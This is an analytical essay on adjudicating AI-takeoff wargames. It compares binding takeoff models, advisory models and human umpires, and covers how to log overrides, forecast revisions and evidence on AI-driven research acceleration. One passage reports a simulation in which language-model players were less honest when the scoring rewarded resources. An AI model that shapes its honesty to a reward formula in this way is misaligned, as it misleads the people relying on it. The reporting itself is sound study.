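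Military gamers have defended human umpires on other grounds, though their arguments are not evidence that umpires make good rulings about AI. In War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, staff at the US Naval War College respond to critics who wanted more computing in their games. They agree that technology has many benefits but deny that more of it necessarily makes a game more rigorous. Turnitsa expects wargames for discovery to keep needing human adjudicators, with better tools to help them.

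How much the objection matters depends on what the organisers want to conclude. RAND's players needed to know who had attacked them before they could choose a response, and this would have been true even if the AI had been six months more or less advanced. But a single ruling about chips could change the finding that Taiwan doesn't determine the outcome. An organiser who leaves capability to an umpire can publish findings that don't depend on the umpire's rulings with some confidence, but would have to show how the umpire ruled before publishing findings that do.

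## The case for a model that advises and an umpire who rules

An umpire's rulings are easier to examine when each can be compared with a model's figure. In the middle view, the model supplies a starting figure or range, and the umpire makes the ruling and explains any departure from it. For example, if a team has moved half of its research compute to safety, the umpire might start from the model's figure of 0.42, lower it because several of the company's best researchers resigned last turn, and announce 0.38.

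The model calculates what people estimate badly in their heads, such as compounding growth over a turn, and the umpire decides what the formulas leave out. *Thumb on the scale* recommends a similar split for AI judges, in which a ledger covers whatever a program can check, a judge decides the rest, and the organisers publish how much of the final score came from the judge.

The same paper has the most direct evidence that a starting figure makes rulings steadier. It used 378 player actions from nine scripted games about an incident in which AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Each action came with the player's own estimate of its chance of success, which a rulebook turned into a target for a 20-sided die. In one version, a language model could adjust the rulebook's target if it gave a reason, and in another it set the target itself. Each model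 then ruled on the same actions again with the same dice rolls. Claude Opus 5 reversed 2.9% of its outcomes when it started from the rulebook and 15.9% when it set the target itself. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 6.1% and 13.5%.

This result is unsurprising, since a judge with an anchor should vary less. We can't tell from it which rulings were right, because the games had no correct answers and no human umpires ruled on the same actions. An umpire who starts from a bad takeoff model could be consistently wrong.

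Some gamers doubt that an exact figure matters much. Jeremy Sepinsky of the research organisation CNA argued at a 2022 forum that players can't predict their own future decisions, and that this limits a game's accuracy more than its combat models do (Burns, Berbrick and colleagues, 2022, *War Gaming Research Forum Adjudication Approaches*). If he is right, an umpire loses little by rounding 0.42 to 0.4. The argument is weaker for takeoff than for combat, because a small error in research speed grows from turn to turn.

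### Tables computed before the game

The simplest arrangement is a printed card of model results, which needs no software in the room. The umpire finds the nearest entry, adjusts it if something unusual has happened, and writes down why.

The US Naval War College's Halsey programme, in which about 15 student officers repeatedly play out wars against particular countries, works roughly like this. According to Burns and colleagues, most of its tables are Excel files that every team can open. The data come from exercises, weapons tests, campaign studies, intelligence and a book of combat assessments that the staff built up from earlier student games. An AI exercise that kept a similar book would need to be careful, because an umpire might mistake an earlier umpire's guess about a data centre strike for evidence.

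Tables usually go wrong by omitting a variable that the full model tracks. Suppose a card based on Gan's model lists results by capability and research share, because teams announce their moves as shares. If a company pauses from month 12 to month 18, its capability is still 0.29 when it resumes. The card gives 0.49 after a three-month turn at the full share, which is correct for a company with the compute of month 12. But the company now has twice that compute, so the full model would give 0.61. Designers can avoid this error by listing the amount of research compute instead of the share, if they notice the problem in time.

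Rounding to the nearest entry on the card also distorts results. If the card has entries only for the full research share and half of it, a team that cuts its research by a fifth gets the full-speed result. Teams that can see the card may soon learn to offer cuts of that size, since these don't slow their progress in the game.

### A live run the umpire may override

With a live run, the umpire sees the model's result before the players do and accepts or changes it. This avoids the gaps in a printed card, but someone has to operate the model and check its output.

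Military gamers have done this with far heavier software. STORM, a simulation of whole military campaigns, has accepted new orders each turn since 2017, normally stopping after every 12 simulated hours. In Global 21, a Naval War College game with more than 700 participants, staff used a set of simulations to work out which ships each side could find and track. Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk report in *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age* that this took extra staff, computers and space. They also warn that if a model takes an hour to run, designers may be tempted to build the turns around that hour. Models of this kind need people to validate outputs, resolve odd results and make decisions while the simulation is running.

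Gan's model takes no noticeable time to run, so an AI exercise could avoid the worst of this, but someone would still have to enter the umpire's changes in the model. Suppose the umpire thinks 0.42 is too high for month 15 and announces 0.35, but nobody changes the figure in the model. The next run starts from 0.42 and, if the company keeps its halved research share, reaches 0.66 by month 18. The players see the AI jump from 0.35 to 0.66 in a single turn.

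If the operator does enter 0.35, the company reaches 0.54. The umpire's correction of 0.07 grows to 0.12 in one turn, because a less capable AI also contributes less to research. Umpires should therefore decide whether they are correcting the level or a parameter. Lowering the level makes sense if a month's work has been lost. If the umpire disagrees with the model's assumption about how research responds to compute, the parameter needs to change, because a single change to the level won't fix later turns.

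### Rules for overriding a simulation

The US Army had to work out such rules for a March 2011 experiment led from Fort Benning, Georgia. The experiment involved 496 people at several sites and five linked simulations of an assault into hostile territory. Yanoschik (2011), in *Improving Virtual / Constructive Training and Experimentation with Human Adjudication*, lists the kinds of error that call for a human adjudicator: a pistol shot destroys a tank, an undamaged bridge stops traffic, or an aircraft can see ground troops who can't see it.

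In Yanoschik's experience, leaders mostly deal with such errors as they come up. This seems quick, but the decisions are inconsistent and nobody records them. Participants then lose confidence in the simulation, and one side may gain an unfair advantage or appear to. Analysts can no longer tell which results came from the simulation. Yanoschik didn't measure confidence, so his claim that participants lose it is a practitioner's judgment, though a plausible one. If the umpire changes a result only after a team complains, the other teams have good reason to complain too.

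His procedure has six steps:

1. List the situations that will justify an override before the event starts.
2. Choose who decides. He wants a leader who knows the real equipment, a representative of each side, someone who understands the software, an analyst and a recorder.
3. Agree on the correction for each situation in detail, down to how much fuel a restored vehicle has.
4. Require a written request that gives the time, the units involved and the exact change wanted, and log every request and decision.
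5. Apply the rules quickly and consistently during play.
6. Review the decisions each day, and don't change the procedure during the event without consulting those it affects.

Representatives of both sides are there to establish what happened. In one experiment at Fort Benning, a player asked for 15 soldiers back because an enemy soldier had "appeared out of nowhere" and started shooting. The other side explained that the soldier had spent about four hours creeping into position unseen. The simulation was right, but a sympathetic umpire might have overruled it.

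The log also prevents errors in the analysis. If the enemy destroys ten tanks, the umpires restore four, and the enemy destroys those four again, a computer may count 14 losses. Without a record of the override, an analyst would overestimate how deadly the enemy's weapons were.

Even with this procedure, many request slips in the 2011 experiment were incomplete or made no sense. Players learned to skip the chain of approval and argue their case in the control room, where they could see information meant to be hidden from them. The staff told the people directly involved about each decision but had no way to inform everyone else, so some players could have been making plans in the false belief that enemy air defences were gone.

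An afternoon AI exercise with a dozen players doesn't need an adjudication team of six, but its designers could still list in advance the situations in which the umpire will override the model, and the correction agreed for each. The obvious candidates are moves for which takeoff models have no input, such as stealing a rival's model weights. Overrides on the list would then be part of the rules, and the umpire would need to give a new reason only for overrides that aren't on it.

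### Several models and their spread

An umpire who doesn't trust any one model can run two or three on the same move, show the players the range and choose a figure. The models need a common unit, such as months of delay. In the worked example, halving the research share at month 12 delayed the end of the takeoff by 1.2 months with a research elasticity of 0.3 and by 3.5 months with an elasticity of 1. Both figures come from one model with different elasticities, and models with different structures could disagree in more ways.

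After each ruling, the operator has to set every model to the capability level the umpire announced, or as close to it as that model's measure of capability allows. Otherwise each model continues from its own earlier projection, and by the fourth turn part of the range between their projections would come from disagreements the umpire had already settled.

People can easily trust a narrow range too much, because takeoff models can agree closely and all be wrong. Most share the same basic loop, and if they all leave out the loyalty of a company's staff, they can all be wrong about a mass resignation. *Thumb on the scale* tested something similar with a panel of four language models. The prediction was that the panel's ruling would depart from the rulebook more often when its members disagreed widely. It departed in 9.1% of cases when they mostly agreed and 10.5% when they disagreed widely,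 and the correlation was 0.02. Takeoff models aren't language models, so their spread might be more informative, but an organiser would have to test that before relying on it.

A range also lets an umpire pick a defensible figure to match almost any belief. An umpire who expects a slow takeoff can choose the lowest figure every turn without ever overriding the model.

### A world drawn at random

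Designers can make uncertainty about takeoff part of the game. Before play, they write down several sets of parameters and draw one at random. The umpire uses that set throughout. The players know the possible sets, but not which one was drawn until the umpire reveals it after the game.

In the worked example, the research elasticity determined whether a company acting at month 9 would lose less time by halving its research share or by pausing. A team that doesn't know the elasticity has to decide which mistake it would rather risk, much as a real company would.

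RAND's *Wargaming the Future of Climate Change* describes a related design in a climate game for the US military, set in South Asia in the 2040s. In each one-year turn, players draw one of 31 hazard cards and work out what the hazard would do to food supplies, infrastructure and politics. They see each hazard as it arrives, whereas a hidden takeoff parameter would affect every turn unannounced.

Each group plays in only one world, so a team that paused and did well may conclude that pausing works when it was lucky in the draw. Repeating the exercise helps less than organisers might expect, because with four equally likely worlds and a fresh draw each time, four sessions have less than a one in ten chance of covering all four. Organisers who plan four sessions should instead use each world once, in random order. After the game, they can also show each group how its decisions would have fared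 in the other worlds, at least for the turn in which it made them.

The choice between these arrangements depends partly on what the exercise is for. Philip Dupree of the Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory told the forum reported by Burns and colleagues that games for discovering problems need only plausible outcomes, while games that compare capabilities need accurate tables. By that standard, a hidden draw would suit an exercise about how officials cope with uncertainty. An organiser who wants to compare two policies should hold the parameters fixed and allow few overrides.

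### Starting figures from forecasters

A starting figure can also come from professional or amateur forecasters. A 2026 RAND paper is about how combining forecasting with games can strengthen decisions, learning and strategic assessment in US defence organisations, according to Society Speaks' summary, *Integrating Forecasting with Gaming* (2026). The summary doesn't mention a trial or specify what forecasters would give an umpire.

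*Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, by Anca Agachi and Miriam Pasternak Jørgensen of RAND and Molly Hickman of the forecasting platform Metaculus, takes an exploratory approach to combining scenario planning with crowd forecasts. In *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, also from RAND, Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026) want forecasting to support, not replace, intelligence analysts' existing methods, including scenario planning. An advisory takeoff model would play much the same role for an umpire.

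In an AI exercise, forecasters could estimate before play when the Automated Coder will arrive, and designers could use their probabilities to weight the hidden draw. After the game, organisers could send the forecasters questions that the players disputed, such as how fast a company could replace chips after a strike on its data centres. Forecasters would have more trouble during play, because nobody can score a forecast about a strike that never happens. Organisers would also have to find their own forecasters, because the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which collected forecasts from several thousand people, has closed.

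### Language models between the players and the model

Players describe their moves in sentences, but takeoff models need numerical inputs. In 2022, Will Startin of the Navy Warfare Development Command said that his team had yet to find a satisfactory tool for automatically interpreting players' intentions. Language models are now an obvious candidate. One could convert "We're moving half our research compute to safety" into a proposed research share of 0.25 from month 12, and prompt for the move's duration.

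The language model could also fill in missing details without asking the team. The worked example showed that a team's wording can make the difference between a two-month delay and none, so the language model could settle that difference without the team knowing. The remedy is to show the team the proposed inputs and get its agreement before the run. The trials described below tested other uses of language models, so they don't show how well one can translate a team's wording into inputs.

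Faculty at the US Army War College used language models to analyse moves and write up results. According to War Room, they uploaded both teams' plans, the scenario and course material, then asked the model to find where the plans clashed and recommend an outcome. They gave it no criteria, and it generated three: the balance between risk and decisiveness, how well each plan combined different kinds of forces, and each plan's use of allies. It then wrote a timeline of events and an intelligence report for the students.

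The faculty found that these criteria broadly matched the curriculum, but learned what they were only after the language model had chosen them. The faculty also corrected invented details and sometimes changed outcomes to serve the lesson, for instance so that students would have to rescue a disabled ship. Different groups used ChatGPT, Claude or Grok, so students in different seminars may have played under different unwritten rules. The exercise tested whether the method was workable in a classroom, not whether the three systems would have recommended the same outcome.

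A 2026 simulation of the AI race used no human players. Each of four language models played the company that had developed it, and three kinds of jury, each made up of three language models, judged the game. The first checked proposed actions against the rules and the company's resources. After the actions took effect, the second scored the state of the world and each company's conduct, and the third adjusted the values of the American and Chinese governments. The third jury used the median of its members' views and could move a value by at most five points on a 100-point scale each turn. A human umpire could adopt a similar limit on overrides.

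Runs lasted only three turns, and the developers were mainly testing whether the system worked. Their first judges struggled with the arithmetic of enforcing resource limits, a problem that newer language models solved. When the scoring formula gave more weight to resources, companies concentrated on acquiring compute and capital, and when it gave more weight to conduct, they were more honest and held back in the race. Anyone who saw only the companies' behaviour might have attributed it to the nature of AI competition rather than to the formula.

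A language model can also bring a hidden bias to a game. The April 2025 trial of Snow Globe, the CIA and In-Q-Tel system, gave six people AI assistants to help them respond to a geopolitical crisis, so it tested advice to players, not umpiring. But *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* reports that in earlier tests a small language model, Mistral 7B, often favoured negotiation even when that didn't fit the character it was playing. If such a model were the umpire, a crisis over a stolen AI might calm down for reasons that nobody had written into the scenario. The developers consider a language model's tendency to invent things useful in an umpire, who has to produce events that no one planned. That may be true of a minister's resignation, but an invented figure for a company's compute would carry an error into every later turn.

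Language models add a second set of hidden assumptions, and careful instructions don't remove them. In *Thumb on the scale*, both judges received the same instruction to start from the rulebook and adjust where the argument warranted it. Gemini kept the rulebook's difficulty in 92.9% of its rulings and Opus in 16.4%. An organiser who chose between them would also have chosen how much the rulebook counted, probably without knowing it. The panel members could also answer that they weren't sure, but none did in 1,511 rulings. It seems safest to let a language model propose inputs and describe results, while the players confirm the inputs and the umpire sets any figure that carries over to the next turn.

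### Does the bias come back?

A supporter of binding models can object that letting umpires overrule the model restores the problem it was supposed to solve. If umpires accept results they like and change those they don't, the final capability levels are the umpires' opinions, presented with a model's authority. Yanoschik mentions the opposite policy, letting simulations run without overrides, and leaves it for others to investigate.

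Defenders of the middle view reply that reviewers can study logged overrides, which they can't do with an umpire's unrecorded intuition. Suppose an umpire overrides the model six times in a game and slows the AI down every time. If changes in either direction were equally likely, all six would go the same way only about once in 32 games. The reviewers would have good reason to suspect that a consistent belief was behind the overrides. They would then know to investigate whether the umpire was biased or the model was too fast, which they couldn't tell from the log alone.

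Checks on an umpire's fairness should cover individual rulings as well as the average, because an umpire who favoured one company and penalised another could still look fair on average. The language model panel in *Thumb on the scale* changed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but 24 changes helped the players and 16 hurt them, so the number of successes rose by only eight.

Reviewers also need to know which conclusions depend on the overrides. One finding from the scripted games, about whether a new generation of AI agents would resume its predecessors' work, rested on 15 rulings. How often it appeared changed in every repeat by the same judge. A finding that rested on 190 rulings changed in only one game of one repeat. If an AI exercise concludes that an early pause prevented a disaster, and that conclusion depends on a single override in month 15, the organisers should publish the override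 with the conclusion.

But a log of overrides omits the results an umpire accepted. An umpire who expects a slow takeoff may examine every fast result for mistakes and accept the slow ones unchecked. Even if each override had a sound reason, the game would still lean towards a slow takeoff. To catch this, umpires could write down their own estimate every turn before they see the model's figure. This takes only a few seconds per company, and it would also show how much the model's figure influences the umpire's judgement.

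With that addition, a logged override seems better than a hidden judgment or a known error that nobody is allowed to correct. But the argument depends on people filling in the log, and the facilitators of *Intelligence Rising* completed their documentation form for fewer than half of their games. An organiser who can't spare someone to keep the record would do better to allow only the overrides on the prepared list.

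## Whether the models are sound enough to decide a game

A takeoff model can put the Automated Coder in the wrong year and still rank players' moves correctly. Unlike a forecaster, a game designer mostly doesn't need the right date, because the designer chooses when the scenario opens and players learn by comparing moves. They want to know whether halving research loses more time than pausing it, or whether stolen methods help more than extra chips. An error that delays every option by the same two years doesn't affect the comparison.

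This standard is lower but harder to check. Anyone can check a forecast once the predicted date arrives, but a company that has halved its research can't go back and pause it instead to compare the outcomes.

### The record on dates

Nobody can score the main forecasts yet, because the milestones are still ahead. But the AI Futures Project publishes its revisions in detail, and they have been large. With the middle values of Eli Lifland, one of the builders, the model behind *AI 2027* forecast a superhuman coder in January 2027. That milestone is slightly more demanding than the Automated Coder. The December 2025 model forecast it for December 2031. Under a different assumption about how AI's time horizon grows, the gap between the two forecasts is a little over three years.

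The group also worked out where the five years came from. About two came from assuming that AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding, a change due partly to a bug in the old code. Treating experiment compute as an input, which the old model didn't do, added about a year. Slower projected growth in compute and staff added about another year, as did new parameter values. Only about seven months of the total came from AI systems improving more slowly than the old model had predicted.

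In 2026 the forecasts moved earlier again. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland's median for the Automated Coder moved from early 2032 to mid 2030. Part of the change came from new measurements, which led Lifland and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo to estimate that the time horizon was doubling about every four months instead of every five and a half. But Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

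The biggest change came in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They mean an AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of them had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. The main reason for the change was a METR report on Anthropic, from which they calculated that AI had made overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026.

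The forecasts are therefore back near the year that the cruder model gave in 2025. This doesn't vindicate that model, because a bug contributed to its result. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that quantitative measures of AI progress were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised this estimate to about 75%. But Lifland and colleagues estimate that the speed-up from AI itself is five months ahead of the scenario.

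The source of these jumps matters more than their size, because a designer can set the opening date by hand. Many of them came from assumptions about how much AI speeds up research and how much research needs compute, and an organiser running the model live would use those assumptions to judge players' moves. The April 2025 version had no input for experiment compute, so an organiser who ran it live would have given a team no penalty for losing that compute.

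### How far the builders trust their own output

The model's builders adjust its output using their own judgment. In December 2025, Lifland made its date for the Automated Coder about a year and a half later, mainly to allow for mistakes he hadn't found and a possible shortage of data. He also raised the chance that superintelligence would follow within three years, from 43% to 60%, because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip production and the wider economy. Kokotajlo made all the dates a year later. In August 2026, Brendan Halstead, another builder, lowered the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. He also gave a one-in-four chance that hidden delays would stretch even the fastest takeoffs to at least six months.

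A rule that binds an umpire to the computed figure would therefore give the model more authority than its builders do. Their own practice is closer to the advisory arrangement. But their judgment hasn't obviously done better than the formulas. In December 2025, Lifland and Kokotajlo both moved their forecasts for the Automated Coder to later dates, and within a year the evidence had led them to move the forecasts earlier.

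### titotal's critique and the reply

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the timeline model behind *AI 2027*. It mainly criticized a curve that the forecasters had given a lot of weight. METR had found that AI's time horizon was growing exponentially, but this curve rises faster and reaches infinity at a finite date. titotal drew two faster-than-exponential curves through METR's measurements, each with three adjustable numbers. Both fitted closely, but by 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a few months.

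titotal also objected that every simulation started from a time horizon of exactly 15 minutes, although METR's measurements had wide error bars. When titotal ran the model backwards from 2025, it fitted the past badly. titotal wanted either strong theoretical grounds or tests against data before anyone made decisions based on such a model, and thought this one had neither.

The forecasters conceded a good deal in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, and they paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. They blamed the model's poor fit to the past largely on a bug, and fixing it moved their median forecast for a superhuman coder by nine months. Fixing everything the two critics had found, along with a few problems the forecasters found themselves, moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027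 fell from about 55% to 30%.

They defended the curve and said they should have given it more than the original 45% weight. An AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon by definition. If a finite amount of effective compute can produce such an AI, the time horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. This is a good argument that such growth will happen eventually, but it doesn't show that it will happen soon, which a forecast for 2027 requires.

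They also argued that a model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. This argument is stronger for games than for forecasts, because an umpire has to announce something for month 15 even if nobody knows what would happen. Most of titotal's points concern dates, which a designer can set by hand. But the bug affected the estimate of how much AI speeds up research between the present and the superhuman coder, and a live model would use that estimate in every turn before the milestone.

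Military modellers had heard similar complaints. In *The Base of Sand Problem* (1991), Paul Davis, who had worked on RAND's automated wargames, and Donald Blumenthal argued that the Pentagon was building ever more elaborate combat models on poorly tested ideas about how battles work. They wanted more research into combat itself as well as better software. Combat modellers can test their ideas against past battles, but there has been no AI takeoff to test takeoff models against.

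### Which assumptions decide which move pays

Gan's model shows which disputes can change the order of two moves. Its formula for progress has the general form:

$$\frac{dF}{dt} = \theta \, h(F)\,(xK)^{e}$$

Here *e* is the research elasticity, and *h*(*F*) covers everything that depends on how advanced the AI already is, including how much it helps with research and how much harder ideas have become to find. Gan sets *h*(*F*) = 10^*F*.

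The takeoff ends when the company has accumulated a fixed amount of research input. If the designers refit θ so that an undisturbed takeoff lasts 18 months, that amount is whatever the company would have put in over 18 months, and *h* drops out. The end dates in the worked example, month 20.0 for halving the research share and month 22.4 for pausing, therefore don't depend on how much AI helps with research. Without any AI help, the company would be at 0.55 in month 12 instead of 0.29, and players would see a steady climb instead of a late surge, but each move would delay the end by the same number of months as it does with AI help.

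The order of the two moves depends on the elasticity and on how much time is left. Let *G* be the factor by which research capacity, (*xK*)^*e*, would have grown between the move and the undisturbed end of the takeoff. Measured against capacity at the time of the move, it has to reach these levels before the takeoff ends:

- **If the team halves its research share:** 1 + 2^*e* (*G* − 1), counted as if the team still had its full share
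- **If the team pauses for six months:** 2^*e* + (*G* − 1)

Halving causes a shorter delay than pausing whenever *G* is below 2. Since compute doubles every six months, this happens when fewer than 6/*e* months remain, where *e* is the elasticity. The threshold is 20 months with an elasticity of 0.3, 12 months with 0.5 and 6 months with 1.

The two standards aren't fully separate, because a model that is wrong about the length of the takeoff can rank the moves wrongly. With an elasticity of 0.5, a company in month 12 loses less time by halving if the takeoff lasts 18 months, but less by pausing if it lasts 30. Lifland's adjusted figures of December 2025 gave a 30% chance of getting from the Automated Coder to superintelligence within one year and 60% within three. With that much uncertainty, nobody can say whether a company that has just built an Automated Coder would lose less time by halving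 or by pausing.

Designers can avoid part of this problem by fixing the length of the takeoff in the scenario, but that doesn't settle the elasticity. Some comparisons have the same result for any positive elasticity. For example, a six-month pause always causes a longer delay than a three-month pause that starts on the same day, but an umpire knows that without a model. The model is most useful when it isn't obvious which option ranks higher, and its disputed assumptions matter in those cases.

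### Whether scarce compute holds back AI researchers

The more experiments AI researchers need to run to make progress, the more a company loses by giving up chips.

The best recent evidence that AI labour speeds up research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data on models, compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) summarises the results in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR estimated that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the explanation. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. *AI is dramatically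 accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. In a game that opened today, a three-month turn would give Anthropic's team as much progress as 3.3 months at the old pace if the lowest figure is right, and 8.7 months if the highest is. Outsiders can't easily narrow the range because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

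The economics blogger Karthik Tadepalli largely agreed with the findings at first, then changed his mind. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he points out that METR ruled out training compute as the main explanation but not experiment compute. When researchers become more productive, a company has good reason to give them more chips for experiments, so some of the acceleration probably came from the chips. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), he uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. After accounting for the extra chips, he puts AI's share of the acceleration below half.

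Tadepalli also doubts the informal polls in which Anthropic's staff put the speed-up in their own work as high as 12 times. He calculates that even with a speed-up of 7, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experiment compute, than its best AI models. He suspects the researchers would disagree. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to use frontier AI instead of the older GPT-5.2, the median answer was 30% of the team's compute or 40% of its headcount. He calculates that this implies a speed-up of only about 1.3.

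An umpire could use the OpenAI answers to roughly compare losses of chips with losses of staff. If losing 30% of its compute hurts a team about as much as losing 40% of its staff, then a raid that destroys a third of a company's research chips should hurt it more than a rival hiring away a third of its researchers. The answers are opinions rather than measurements, but they come from people who work with both chips and researchers every day.

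A change in training methods could also explain the acceleration, without any contribution from AI labour or extra chips. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running series of comments begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Coding agents weren't yet good enough to explain the jump. Anthropic's models had a similar jump in late 2025, which might be because the company made the same change later. If so, an umpire can infer little about the research elasticity from the acceleration.

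Labour and experiment compute have probably been growing together at Anthropic, so its overall pace can't show how much each contributes. To separate them, a company would have to change one without the other and publish the results. But neither extreme looks likely. If compute hardly mattered, OpenAI's researchers would give up more than 30% of it for a better AI, and if only compute mattered, they would give up nearly all their colleagues. Using Greenblatt's exponent of 0.45 instead of Gan's 0.5 moves the break-even point between halving and pausing only from 12 months to about 13.

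### Whether ideas get harder to find

How fast ideas get harder to find doesn't affect the order of those two moves if the length of the takeoff is fixed. But it helps determine both that length and how much a company gains by automating its research before its rivals do.

Within eight months, the AI Futures Project changed its mind about whether each doubling of the progress multiplier would come faster than the last. In the *AI 2027* takeoff model, once AI did all the research, each doubling took about 70% as long as the one before. In the December 2025 model, with Lifland's middle values and improvements in research taste alone, each takes 20% longer. The group attributes most of the difference to a new estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves. Even then, doublings got faster in 38% of its simulations, and in 17% they sped up at least as sharply as in the old model. If a game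 ran the model live with only the middle values, players would never see a takeoff driven by taste alone, although the group considered one quite likely.

Some algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a method that improves efficiency by 1.1 times in a small run but 4 times in one that uses 100,000 times as much compute. Past gains from better software therefore came partly from larger runs, and a company with a fixed stock of chips couldn't count on repeating them. Davidson thinks the effect is probably small, because companies seem to measure their progress every few months, and compute doesn't grow much in that time. He asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

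### What the models leave out

Most takeoff models combine better data and better algorithms into one number, software efficiency. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to measure the two separately. They trained small models on combinations of public training methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12.0 times as efficient, and better training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their training runs were tiny by the standards of AI companies, and they tested the resulting models on fairly easy questions. If large runs behave similarly, a team that steals a rival's training data could gain more than one that steals its algorithms. But an umpire using most takeoff models would enter both thefts as the same kind of increase in software efficiency.

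Agreements between companies can also depend on a measure that the models don't include. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that AI companies commit to limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well an AI predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replies for Anthropic that loss doesn't reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches the AI skills such as solving science problems and writing code. In a game, a team could keep to a limit based on loss alone and still make its AI more capable, and the umpire would have to decide by how much.

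Real work is messier than the benchmarks behind some of the models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark estimates of AI time horizons, meaning the length of tasks that the AI completes 80% of the time, with data from inside two AI companies. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If an umpire uses benchmarks to announce a time horizon of 100 hours, the AI might manage only three-hour tasks in OpenAI's own research. The error might not change which move delays a company most, but it could easily change when the government team decides to intervene.

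In the AI Futures Model, better AI research leads fairly directly to AI that surpasses experts in every field. Tadepalli notes that people who expect slower progress often dispute this step, because AI may need data from outside AI research to master other fields. The findings about Anthropic don't bear on this objection. If the sceptics are right, a government team could delay a dangerous ability in biology by restricting access to laboratories and their data, even while AI research accelerated. None of the models in this report's earlier table of moves has an input for such restrictions.

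### When training compute is the main lever

Suppose the government team's main power in a game is to cap the size of training runs, and the umpire raises capability only when a company trains with more compute. Anthropic's recent acceleration could hardly happen in such a game, because faster growth in training compute didn't cause it. Players would overestimate how tightly a cap on training controls AI progress. To reproduce what METR found, the designers would have to let AI labour speed up research separately. They would also need to track experiment compute to allow for Tadepalli's objection.

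Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in AI capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, so they would have been legal if a government team had capped training runs at that level. But he also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The algorithms come from experiments, which need chips. Together, these points are reasons to let the government team limit all the compute that companies use for research, not only their largest training runs.

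Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose much the same measure for the real world. They estimate that capping capability research at 15% of a company's compute from January 2027, down from 64% in their example, would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. In Gan's model, the same proportional cut at the start of an 18-month takeoff causes a delay of 6.5 months with a research elasticity of 0.3, 9 months with 0.5 and nearly 12 months with 1. Gan took the 18 months from the AI Futures Project, which also published the proposal, so the estimates aren't fully independent. Still, an umpire could defend a ruling that a cut this deep delays a takeoff by between six months and a year.

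### The smallpox rate in Dark Winter

A disputed number has shaped an exercise for senior officials before. In June 2001, the Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense Strategies and its partners ran Dark Winter, a tabletop exercise about a smallpox attack on the United States, with former senator Sam Nunn playing the president. In the scenario, the attack infected about 3,000 people, and the designers assumed that each patient would infect ten others. The players heard a worst-case forecast of three million cases by the fourth generation of the disease, which is 3,000 multiplied by ten three times.

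Critics thought ten infections per patient was far too high. Martin Meltzer and colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (2001) reviewed past outbreaks and found that each patient had infected fewer than two other people on average. They used three in their own model of an attack. Milton Leitenberg, a scholar of biological weapons, later criticised the exercise for using a rate so far above the historical record.

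Tara O'Toole, Michael Mair and Thomas Inglesby replied for the organisers in *Shining Light on "Dark Winter"* (2002). They had based the rate on outbreaks that began when travellers brought smallpox to Europe after the disease had disappeared there. In the winter outbreaks most like their scenario, the first patients had each infected ten or more people. Americans also had little immunity left, because routine vaccination had ended decades earlier.

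The reply is a reasonable defence of a transmission rate of ten for the first round of infections, before doctors recognise the disease. It is weaker for later rounds, when people avoid one another and health workers isolate patients and vaccinate their contacts. The rate depends partly on what the players do, so using a single value for the whole epidemic means assuming that their response fails. The organisers presented the forecast as a worst case, but players had to make decisions with it in front of them.

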